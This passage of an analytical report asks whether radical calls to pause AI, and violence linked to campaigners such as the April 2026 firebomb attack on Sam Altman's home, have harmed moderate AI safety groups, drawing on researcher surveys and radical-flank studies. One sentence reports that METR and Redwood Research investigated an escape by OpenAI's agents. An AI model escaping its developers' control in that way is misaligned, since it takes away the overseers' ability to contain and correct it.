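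Almost none of these people signed in the hope of getting a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and many worried about misinformation, job losses or the concentration of power. They shared a feeling that AI was moving too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators or the public to notice.

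Some experts, then, signed the letter despite the risk of looking foolish for requesting something unlikely to happen. They treated the request as a way to get attention, much as trade unions open negotiations by asking for more than they expect to get.

These signatories also did not talk as if AI developers were their enemies. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, blamed competition and said companies would not pause because they could not trust each other to do the same. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave cautious companies "some cover". This is close to Grace's idea of caution as cooperation. But Perilli doubted that anyone who might be first to build human-level AI would let a group of researchers or ethicists get in the way.

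Struckman and Kupiec point out that they heard only from people who had signed the letter. They would have missed any researcher who read it and decided never to work with safety people again. Finding such people requires a survey that includes researchers who would not have signed.

### What researchers told surveys

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, has asked AI researchers about the future since 2016. Its fourth survey took place in December 2024, and the group published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, compares them with earlier rounds. Together with the figure that Grace gave in 2022, they cover the period before and after the letter:

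| Survey | Median chance of human extinction or similarly severe loss of power | Year by which machines have an even chance of beating humans at every task |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5–10% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 10% | 2042 |

In the last column, machines have to do each task better and more cheaply. By the end of 2024 the median researcher was at least as worried as before the letter, which is evidence against the idea that the letter would make researchers dismiss the danger. About half of researchers gave the worst outcomes a chance of 10% or more, and about a quarter gave them 25% or more.

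In 2023, researchers expected such machines twelve years earlier than they had in 2022, yet they were no more worried. A believer in well-poisoning could argue that annoyance with the letter cancelled out some of the extra alarm. If so, the annoyance didn't last long, since the median doubled in the next survey. Small changes in these figures may also mean little, because the answers depend heavily on the question. When researchers estimated when machines could automate every occupation, rather than every task, the 2024 answer was 2098.

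The survey may have missed the researchers who matter most for this question. AI Impacts emailed invitations to nearly 20,000 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients answered. After the group removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. It found recipients through papers in academic venues, where the leading AI companies publish less and less, so the survey probably underrepresents people at those companies. Researchers who had come to despise AI safety might well have deleted an email from a group that studies AI risk.

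Researchers can also believe in the danger without respecting the people who warn about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to testing the forecast because it asked about safety work itself. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, most of them academics. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

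About 43% of respondents thought that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, so a fair number must have held that view while also thinking that researchers should be concerned. This is good news for safety researchers looking for colleagues, because someone can find the warnings excessive without objecting to safety work. Respondents from industry objected to safety work the least, though there were only about eighteen of them.

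Field asked these questions only once, so his figures can't show whether attitudes changed after the letter. About one in ten of his respondents worked on AI safety, and people interested in the subject may have been more willing to answer. In the comments, one respondent did complain that the United States was copying the "incredibly stupid behavior of Europe" by restricting AI development while its enemies overtook it. But he was criticizing governments and didn't mention safety researchers.

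Some researchers may be sceptical because they don't know the basic ideas of AI safety, rather than because a campaign offended them. Field's results also fit this explanation. About 63% of his respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that the risks were overstated. The correlation was weak, though, and concern may lead people to read about safety rather than the other way round.

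Field also had each respondent read a short text, either a warning about technology or a news article for comparison. Opinions barely changed, even among those who read a vivid account of where AI was heading. This suggests that a single letter may also do little to turn researchers against safety work. But Byrnes and Ngo were worried about a long political fight, and the effect of a few minutes of reading is weak evidence of how researchers would respond to one.

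By late 2026, many AI researchers themselves favoured slowing down. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% of the 103 AI researchers surveyed by the publication Cybernews in the first days of October wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development. The two articles may describe the same survey, with people who wanted a complete stop accounting for the difference, so counting them as two results would be unwise.

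Judging by the Cybernews figures, Alexander's comparison with oilmen also seems flawed. Nearly half of the researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and only about 29% expected it to be bad. At least about a tenth of the sample must therefore have wanted to slow down without expecting a bad outcome. Researchers can like AI and make their living from it but still want it to arrive later, while few oilmen feel that way about oil.

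### Inside the companies

The academic surveys provide the least evidence about people at the leading AI companies, whose goodwill Alexander most wanted to keep. By 2026 some of those people were asking for a slowdown themselves, including Anthropic's chief executive and the 1,300 employees who signed the letter that Encode helped with. The employees wanted to slow the automation of AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones. That is a narrower request than a pause on all large models, but they were still asking for limits on their own employers.

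Cooperation with outside safety groups had not collapsed either. More than three years after the pause letter, METR and Redwood Research looked into the escape of OpenAI's agents. Alexander had feared that a hostile campaign would end this kind of work. But the investigation is limited evidence that calls to slow AI did not harm cooperation, because an embarrassed company has its own reasons to let outsiders investigate, and neither group had spent those years campaigning against OpenAI.

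Taken literally, Byrnes's forecast has therefore done badly. If calls to slow AI had made researchers in general see safety people as enemies and Luddites, so many researchers would probably not have later made such calls themselves. His other prediction, that attempts to slow AI by regulation would fail, could still prove right.

This doesn't show that the calls did no harm. AI systems improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, and some did alarming things, which would have worried researchers whatever campaigners did. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of every 100 researchers were friendly to safety work in 2022, that events alone would have raised this to 70, and that the pause letter put off five. A survey would find 65, and the letter would seem to have helped even though it did harm. If events alone would have raised the number only to 60, a result of 65 would mean the letter had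 won over five. Surveys can't distinguish these cases because nobody can survey researchers in a world without the letter.

The companies' interests changed as well. Alexander noted in 2022 that large AI companies might be delighted by rules that let only three of them do advanced research, as long as they did it slowly. A leading company may welcome limits that would have annoyed it when it was behind. Its support for a slowdown, or that of employees who own its shares, is therefore only partial evidence that campaigners have kept its goodwill.

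Open letters also show only the people who agree with them. Thirteen hundred employees can sign while many of their colleagues are privately furious, and those colleagues leave no record unless someone asks them. Ngo's worry is even harder to check this way, because he feared losing talented young people who never join the field. A student who hears someone at a safety meeting compare AI researchers to Hitler, and decides to study robotics instead, won't show up in an open letter. Safety groups could learn something by asking people who turned down their job offers why they did, and whether any campaign influenced the decision.

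## Do radical groups help or hurt moderate ones in other movements?

Surveys of AI researchers can't show what those researchers would have thought if nobody had published a pause letter. People who study other movements have partly solved this problem with experiments in which they describe protest groups differently to different participants and compare the answers. They can also study decades of real campaigns.

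### Contrast and assimilation

A £40 bottle of wine seems moderately priced beside a £200 one, an effect psychologists call contrast. But someone who gets food poisoning at one branch of a restaurant chain will probably avoid the other branches too. Psychologists call this assimilation, because the diner treats the branches as one thing and judges them all by the worst.

A legislator who has just heard a plea to halt AI could become more or less receptive to a group that wants incident reporting. Critics of pause campaigns fear the second reaction, a form of guilt by association called assimilation.

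Whether radical groups help or hurt moderate ones depends above all on whether the audience sees them as separate. If it does, people who dislike the radicals have no reason to avoid the moderates. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, also expect the behaviour of moderates and opponents to matter. A moderate group that publicly distances itself from the radicals should gain more from the contrast. Opponents who persuade people that the two groups are one could shrink that gain or turn it into a loss. Timing may also matter, because someone who hears from both groups in one afternoon will compare them, while someone who meets the moderates six months later may remember only a vague dislike of AI campaigners.

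How radical a group is also depends on the audience. Herbert Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, defines radicalism by how far outside audiences see a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate. Senators could therefore see a demand to halt AI as radical while voters see it as fairly ordinary.

### Civil rights and a blocked motorway

The sociologist Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" and did the first systematic research on it. He studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine about protest, found that radicals had helped moderates. Donations are firmer evidence of support than survey answers because donating costs money. But donations and radicalism could have risen together for other reasons. Simpson and colleagues point out that activists sometimes turn to drastic tactics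 because a moderate group is winning a growing share of public attention and support, so the moderates' success could have caused the radicalism.

The political scientist Omar Wasow gave a less encouraging account of the same period in a 2020 study, summarised in *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024). He found that where Black protests turned violent, public discussion shifted from "civil rights" to "social control", and more white voters chose the Republicans. According to *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025), Wasow argued that peaceful protest, by contrast, could help the wider movement through press coverage of police or bystanders attacking the protesters.

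Haines and Wasow could both be right, since donors may have given more to moderate organisations while white voters turned against the cause as a whole. But Wasow's evidence is about violence and votes for parties rather than support for moderate groups, so it is weak evidence about a petition for a treaty.

Evidence from other real cases is also mixed. Dasch and colleagues cite research finding that the Green Party won fewer votes where environmental sabotage had happened nearby, and that a riot in Barcelona reduced support for an anti-austerity movement. But they also cite a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, which found that conservatives were more supportive of the protesters' main policy goals if both peaceful and violent protests had taken place nearby.

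The best-known recent case is Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) used nationally representative surveys of 1,415 people from before and after the campaign. Within two weeks, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to greater support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder group, and stronger identification with it.

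The study measured reactions to a real blockade, which is a great advantage over using an invented one. But the researchers couldn't choose who heard about it. A UN climate summit was also in the news that month, and someone who started following climate news could have become more aware of Just Stop Oil and fonder of Friends of the Earth without either change causing the other.

### Experiments with disruptive protest

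In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff tested whether extreme protest reduces support for a movement. They counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Their six experiments covered movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. The dilemma is that disruption also attracts attention, which activists need.

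People dislike a group that blocks their road, but well-poisoning occurs only if that dislike spreads to other groups. Experimenters disagree about whether it does.

The largest experiment, reported in the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, gives critics of radical protest the most support. A representative sample of 8,001 French people read about a peaceful march, an occupied office, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, those who read about the extreme protests were less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These effects were larger for more extreme protests. The researchers also tested whether extreme protests helped a more moderate climate group and found no evidence that they did.

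Joly and colleagues found much less damage in Germany. They gave 1,698 people a news report about a climate protest in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park next to the transport ministry. In two others they blocked the street, and in one of those, drivers attacked them. Support for the action fell from 8.0 on an 11-point scale to 5.9 when the protesters blocked the street, but support for their demands hardly changed. People's feelings about Fridays for Future, a milder climate group, hardly changed either, and neither did their willingness to vote for any of the main parties.

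The volunteers in that study were more male and more left-wing than Germany as a whole, and most had probably already made up their minds about climate activists, who had been blocking German roads for some time. Of the people who read about the protest in the park, 23% later said that the protesters had blocked a street. They seem to have remembered what climate activists usually did rather than what these ones had done. People can therefore blame a group for a blockade it had no part in, although in this case the mistake doesn't seem to have hurt the cause much.

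Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies with a similar result. Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain about peaceful rallies and about blockades with spray paint. The blockades damaged the activists' reputation, but the researchers found no evidence of reduced support for the wider climate movement.

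### When people meet both groups

Simpson and colleagues tested contrast more directly by describing two groups from the same movement to each participant. The first group was either peaceful or disruptive. The second was moderate and was described the same way in both cases. In an experiment on animal rights with 1,116 participants, the disruptive activists blocked traffic and doused streets with the blood and entrails of farm animals. In an experiment on climate change with 1,656 participants, they damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

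In both experiments, participants liked the moderate group better when the other group was disruptive. Average support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.31 to 73.15 on a 100-point scale in the climate one. Each rise is about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant above roughly 56% of those who read about two peaceful groups. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly. Unlike in France, the disruption didn't reduce support for climate policies.

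These are small gains from a favourable set-up, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about one group straight after the other, which invites comparison, and no opponent told them the two groups were secretly the same. The researchers also found slight evidence of assimilation in the climate experiment. Participants thought other people would approve of the moderates more when the first group was disruptive. Once the researchers controlled for this expectation, the disruption seemed to make participants themselves slightly less supportive of the moderates.

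Dasch and colleagues used fake newspaper articles and more violent groups. In a British study, 485 participants read about students who wanted their university to serve greener food, including a violent group that harassed people and injured a security guard. Appearing alongside the violent group raised support for a peaceful group by about 0.50 standard deviations, much more than in Simpson's experiments. But participants also saw the peaceful group as slightly more extreme than when both groups were peaceful, as assimilation would predict.

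The gain was much smaller in an American study of how 455 people viewed groups opposed to fracking. The peaceful group gained 0.16 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance, while the violent group lost more than half a standard deviation compared with an article in which both groups were violent. Only people who sympathised with environmental causes clearly gave the peaceful group more support, and the rest barely reacted. If legislators behave similarly, a radical group might help moderates with politicians who already like the cause and make no difference with those who don't.

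### A sweeping demand made politely

PauseAI has very ambitious demands but doesn't let its members break the law. Nearly all of these studies are instead about drastic tactics in support of demands that are often quite ordinary. Dasch and colleagues explicitly defined their radical groups by methods rather than demands. In AI safety, "radical" more often refers to demands, as it does in the essay *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*.

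Simpson and colleagues' experiments are especially useful here because they varied the first group's demands separately from its tactics. A sweeping demand meant ending all human use of animal products, or ending all use of fossil fuels within a year. This is how much participants supported the moderate group in each case:

| The other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
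|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, modest demand | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Peaceful, sweeping demand | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Disruptive, modest demand | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Disruptive, sweeping demand | 5.17 | 72.80 |

The radical group's tactics increased support for the moderates, but its demands made no reliable difference. A sweeping demand made people identify more with the moderates in the animal rights experiment, but not in the climate one. These results are therefore not evidence that a polite call for a pause would make incident reporting look sensible by comparison.

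Critics can't use these results to show harm either. The group most like PauseAI was peaceful and made a sweeping demand, and moderates did slightly better beside it than beside a peaceful group that wanted little. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. If the four sets of participants in the climate experiment were about the same size, a rough calculation puts the true effect between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 5.5 on the 100-point scale. Any harm to the moderates was therefore probably slight.

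In the animal rights experiment, participants strongly disliked the sweeping demand but didn't hold it against the moderates. The demand cut support for the group that made it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the fall that disruptive tactics caused. This result is evidence against the third premise of the objection, at least where the audience is the general public and can see that there are two groups.

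Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders pay more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want, because a group can polish its mission statement. Legislators may well be different because they have to vote on demands, so a ridiculous demand could annoy them more than a noisy march would.

The AI campaigner Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike to demand that Anthropic pause its work towards human-level AI. A hunger strike mostly harms the striker, so people may react to it differently than they would to a blockade. Joly and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which participants thought better of rebel groups that used demonstrations or hunger strikes than of groups whose tactics they knew nothing about, but blockades and sit-ins did not improve their opinion.

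There is very little direct evidence about AI campaigns, and experiments on them seem to be rare or nonexistent. *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (2023) drew lessons from European protests against genetically modified food because there was no significant research on AI protests. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a catalogue of challenges to AI, credits the 2023 pause letter with stimulating discussion of regulation and safety audits, although no pause followed. If that is right, a sweeping request made room for milder ones. But ChatGPT had come out only four months before the letter, and politicians would surely have discussed regulation anyway.

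### Holly Elmore's argument from animal advocacy

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, came to AI from animal advocacy. In a 2023 forum debate she wrote that people had often told her that anything done in the name of AI safety would reflect on everyone in the field. She had seldom heard this fear among animal advocates, although some of them do much stranger things. In her experience, radical vegans can make it easier for "the reasonable ones" to gain access to institutions. She expects calls for a pause to shift the Overton window similarly, making other safety measures seem less controversial.

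Elmore's best examples are about companies. The Humane League, an animal welfare charity, presses meat producers to treat animals better. Direct Action Everywhere, a more radical group, might break into a factory farm at night, take some of the animals and film the conditions. Companies are more willing to make promises about welfare when the alternative is facing a group like Direct Action Everywhere. Elmore also points out that the Good Food Institute, another charity, could celebrate the meat producer Tyson Foods' investment in a clean meat start-up while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media.

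This is bargaining rather than contrast. It works if Tyson's managers believe that ignoring the moderates would be expensive, whether or not they like them. Elmore thinks public pressure could work on AI companies too. ARC, a research group that tested AI models, was worried about losing access to them, but she suggests that with enough pressure the companies might beg ARC to test their models. Scott Alexander had feared that a fight with the companies would end such access.

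A threat has to be believable to work, though. Activists who break into farms can hurt a company without politicians' help, but a law-abiding pause campaign can hurt an AI company only if politicians might listen to it. If critics are right that a pause has almost no chance, the threat of one is weaker, and we should expect less of this benefit.

Elmore also appeals to older movements. American abolitionists had Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel and Frederick Douglass's speeches, but they also had John Brown's armed uprisings. The National Woman's Party used relentless lobbying and civil disobedience to press for the vote. These examples show that a cause can survive its radicals, but not that the radicals helped, because nobody can test how abolition would have gone without Brown, and a list of famous victories leaves out causes that radicals ruined. Elmore's list also includes the campaign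 for Prohibition in the United States, which took effect in 1920 and was repealed in 1933.

People who replied to Elmore remembered animal advocacy differently. One had often heard people worry that radical vegans would do harm, and had found people less open to arguments about animal welfare after vegans had sworn at them. A campaigner against fur farming said that even sympathetic acquaintances often objected to "our" tactics, by which they meant spilling paint on fur coats and letting animals out of their cages. The campaigner's organisation had never done either, so this is a clear case of assimilation. But the campaigner mentioned no objections to the demand for a ban.

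Another reply was about whether Microsoft's executives would still have signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 open letter on AI risk if pause protests had begun six months earlier. Perhaps they wouldn't have, since executives don't like to be associated with people who are picketing their industry. The worry is reasonable, but it is only a guess.

Elmore answered that people often think they hate PETA, an animal rights group known for provocative stunts, while they quietly move towards its views and then forget they ever disagreed. If so, asking people what they think of PETA would miss its influence, but experiments that measure support for the cause should still detect it. Feinberg and colleagues found that extreme protest made people identify less with causes such as animal rights, and Simpson and colleagues found that disruptive activists didn't change people's plans to eat less meat.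 Neither result fits her account, although the change she describes could take years.

The critic who had complained about swearing vegans preferred the approach of Martin Luther King, who condemned racism without much hostility. Elmore wanted AI campaigners to start with gentle methods like his and never to use violence, but she wouldn't rule out hostility later.

### What is different about AI

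Participants in these experiments got a clear description of each group, but few people get one of an AI safety organisation. The field is small, and most of its groups are little known outside it. Friends of the Earth, by contrast, had been campaigning for about fifty years by the time of Just Stop Oil's motorway protest. A moderate group that nobody has heard of can't gain much from looking reasonable. In a small field, an audience may also connect groups with people they don't control. For instance, Transformer reported that the suspect in a violent attack had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. Elmore thinks such confusion will fade as more people form their own opinions about AI, and among the public it probably will.

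Shared funders are a more serious problem, and they are why Leicht doubts that contrast with radicals will help moderates in AI safety. Simpson and colleagues told participants about each group's aims and tactics, which made the groups easy to tell apart. A participant who learned that one foundation had paid for both the stone-throwers and the lobbyists would have had good reason to treat them as a single operation.

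The audience is different too. Simpson and colleagues chose to study public support, because it often comes before political change, rather than direct pressure on institutions. But an incident-reporting law might depend on a dozen officials and committee staff. A four-point gain in public support would make little difference to them, and one irritated committee chair could stop the bill. The closest match to this audience in the research is Haines's donors, who seem to have rewarded moderates.

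AI campaigners also face organised opponents, which these experiments did not include. Joly and colleagues caution that disruptive protest may do less damage early in a campaign, before a strong counter-movement has formed. The AI industry already has its own campaign groups. One sceptic of AI protests recalled that opponents had made much of Yudkowsky's willingness to enforce an international ban even in the face of nuclear retaliation. This was part of a demand rather than a tactic. Participants who read a short description of a group may pay little attention to its demands, but opponents can repeat the worst one until it is widely known.

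AI campaigners may also have less time to recover from a mistake. Haines's figures cover eighteen years, long enough for donors to decide which organisations to trust. The experiments mostly measured opinions right after people read about a protest, so they can't show whether a bad impression would last through a session of Congress. Many people who worry about AI expect the decisive period to be short, and a political party that turned against everyone in the field might not change its position before that period ended. The short timeline is also a problem for moderates who would rather wait quietly for a better moment.

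## Have violence and attacks on activists discredited mainstream AI safety groups?

Two episodes can serve as rough tests of guilt by association in AI safety. The first consists of an alleged threat against OpenAI in November 2025 and a firebomb attack on its chief executive's home in April 2026. If association does the harm that critics expect, mainstream safety groups should have been worse off afterwards. The second is an online campaign against AI safety groups in September 2026, which followed a resignation. If well-poisoning occurred, the campaign's complaints should have used the radicals' demands to discredit everyone else in AI safety.

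### The threat and the firebomb

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. According to Transformer, the authorities and OpenAI's security staff believed that an activist had made a threat. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that wants to end the development of advanced AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements at the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that radicals can help everyone by raising interest in a subject, but that violence "can bring the whole movement down". Transformer published her comments within days of the lockdown, too early to know whether it had made anyone think worse of other groups.

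A more serious incident followed on 10 April 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's federal complaint (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses owned by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. The bottle briefly set a gate alight and injured nobody, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that threatened Altman, warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and encouraged others to continue his work.

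Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, and he also faces federal explosives and firearms charges. The district attorney calls the incident a "targeted attack", while Moreno-Gama's public defender calls it "a property crime, at best" (KTVU, *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*).

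In June, police were looking for a young woman who they thought might have helped the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home. She had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) does not connect her with any campaign group. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but that the defence was not seeking it for the moment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No court had yet decided whether he carried out the attack or what the motive was.

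### What connected the suspect to campaigners

PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group, but he had posted in its forum on Discord, a chat platform. Anyone could join the forum. He joined about two years before the attack and posted about 34 messages, according to the Associated Press report carried by Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). None contained an explicit call to violence, although PauseAI said that one had been flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI confirmed to CNN that he had posted there in the weeks before the attack.

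His exchange with Stop AI was briefer and more disturbing. Earlier in 2026 he asked on the group's forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", according to Duffy's CNN report, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. Stop AI says that it told him yes and that he stopped posting. The answer was surely correct, but such a rule probably does more for a group's reputation than for public safety, since someone considering violence can go elsewhere. He also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast about AI. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of a health insurer.

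Stop AI also said publicly that it had removed its co-founders after they made "provocative statements regarding violence" in 2025. So opponents can point to a real case of violent talk among campaigners. The removals are a reason to trust the group's current leaders more, but people who read about the removals may mostly remember that its founders talked that way.

Leicht had warned in September 2025 that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control". The attack fits his general point that a movement can't choose who joins it. It is a weaker example of the mass movement he feared, because Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's open forum more than a year before Leicht's essay, when the campaign was small and few people had heard of it.

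The association will probably come up again in court. Moreno-Gama's lawyer has described him as "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. This may help his defense, but it also links peaceful advocacy to a man charged with attempted murder.

### Who blamed the wider movement

Mainstream groups condemned the attack quickly. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had "no place in the conversation about the future of AI". Maxime Fournes of PauseAI called the attack "the opposite of everything we stand for". He told CNN he feared more violence and that it could make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look bad.

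Some people blamed the movement anyway. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published by the newsletter that had attacked Humans First, blamed a whole coalition, from Eliezer Yudkowsky to the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, whose name it got wrong. It also cited a second incident two days later, when police arrested two people outside Altman's home after one reportedly fired a gun. The article offers no evidence of the pair's views on AI, yet its headline calls the attackers the movement's "followers".

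OpenAI's reaction was more divided. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told a newspaper that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at the company, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers". After reading Lehane's full remarks, he said they were more reasonable than he had thought. Altman, the victim of the attack, was gentler with people who worry about AI than the newsletter was. He suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker might have played a part, and he wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were "justified", SFist reports.

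Others praised the attack, including users of X whom Duffy found calling it "justified" and its perpetrator a hero. Transformer quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who thinks such sympathy has little to do with AI safety and comes from anger at billionaires who seem unaccountable. If he is right, some people saw it as an attack on a rich man, and it didn't change their opinion of groups that worry about extinction.

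Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, gave the most hopeful assessment. He told CNN that it was "not unusual" for a movement like this to produce a radical flank, and that violent outbursts have sometimes made moderates more credible. He thought the movement as a whole was "gaining visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe. The gain in visibility is plausible, but leverage depends on AI companies deciding that they would rather deal with moderates, and none had done so when McAdam spoke, within days of the attack. The radical flank experiments also suggest that moderates gain only if people can tell them apart from the violent group, which is harder when a suspect has posted on PauseAI's forum.

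The Dossier and CNN both record blame, but neither reports any measure of damage, such as a poll from before and after the attack, a lost grant, a cancelled meeting or a changed vote. Researchers could have measured any damage with polls, as they did with Just Stop Oil, though most people would presumably not have recognised the groups' names.

Later events make a general collapse in the field's reputation unlikely. AI company employees asked for a slower pace in July, and Altman endorsed the idea in September, five months after someone attacked his home. But alarming events over the summer had made caution more attractive, regardless of the attack's effect. People can also support a proposal from their own executives while still refusing to meet with PauseAI.

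### Do warnings of extinction invite violence?

The Dossier argues that the attack followed from what the movement believes. It asks what moral framework would allow people who think AI could end civilisation to stop at opinion pieces and conference speeches. It says that most AI safety advocates are utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, and that for a utilitarian a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. On this view, they would try petitions first, but if companies keep building more powerful systems and democracy proves too slow, they will start to see patience as a moral failure. The Dossier accepts that campaigners sincerely condemn violence, but says they have never explained what people should do if peaceful methods fail.

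This argument also depends on violence making the catastrophe less likely, a premise the article doesn't defend. A utilitarian who thinks violence would achieve nothing has no reason to commit it, however terrible the catastrophe. It is very hard to see how it would achieve anything, because several companies in more than one country are developing frontier AI. If one lost its chief executive, its competitors would lose nothing, and its other managers would still have the staff, the computers and the models.

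Violence would also lose campaigners the support they need. Slowing AI for long would take laws and probably a treaty, so voters, legislators and some people inside the companies would have to agree to it. Engineers who fear being attacked on the way home are unlikely to support a slowdown. OpenAI has long encouraged its employees to take off their badges before they leave the office. Even in experiments where violence made a peaceful group look better, it damaged the group responsible.

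The argument would also condemn far too many people. Campaigners against nuclear weapons have warned for decades that a war could destroy civilisation, and it doesn't follow that they should shoot missile engineers. Most moral views, including many versions of utilitarianism, contain firm rules against killing, partly because people who feel sure that a murder would save the world are so often wrong. Fournes answers the Dossier's question by saying that PauseAI will "double down" on lawful advocacy. That may not stop AI, but violence would fail too, so people whose peaceful plan fails have no obligation to turn to it.

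The attack also doesn't show whether the warning is true. If a man assaults the owner of a chemical plant because he believes the plant is poisoning the river, the police should arrest him and someone should still test the water. Whether people could lose control of a very capable AI system depends on the system and on the people running it. This argument is logically correct, but it does little to protect a group's reputation, because audiences often judge a claim by the people associated with it.

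Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, makes the milder claim that apocalyptic language, whatever it logically implies, may push a few people towards violence by making ordinary rules seem not to matter any more. This claim is harder to answer. Abrams points to Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and to accept violence as a way of stopping it.

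Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone, so believing in a coming catastrophe can explain only a small part of why somebody becomes violent. In this case, the defence also describes psychosis. But a warning that reaches a very large audience can still lead to several attacks. If one listener in 50 million reacted with violence, a warning that reached 200 million people would lead to four attacks.

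Campaigners could not prevent this by keeping quiet, because many other people also issue warnings. Most of the alarming statements that Abrams quotes come from business leaders such as Elon Musk and Altman himself, who told a Senate hearing that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Promoters of AI may also contribute. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that describing AI's spread as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. On that view, someone who hears that AI may kill everyone will be more desperate if he also hears that nothing can stop it.

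Abrams wants people to keep warning about AI but to base the warnings on facts and avoid "doomerism". This advice is about tone, so a group could follow it and still call for an international halt. PauseAI says it does something more useful by giving frightened people a peaceful way to act. That sounds plausible, and it may have kept other people out of trouble without anyone noticing. But Moreno-Gama had found that peaceful way to act and, if the prosecutors are right, turned to violence anyway.

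### The September 2026 campaign

The second episode began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned and issued a warning. Four days later, Dario Amodei called for slower development. A wave of hostile posts about AI safety groups followed, as did the White House attack on effective altruism.

The accusations were mostly about money and motives. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes posts claiming that people who warn about AI were running a paid influence campaign. Some accounts said the campaign served a left-wing or globalist agenda, and others said it was meant to entrench the power of OpenAI and Anthropic. A plot by progressive donors is a little hard to reconcile with a plot by two of the world's most valuable companies, but both accusations implied that nobody should trust AI safety groups.

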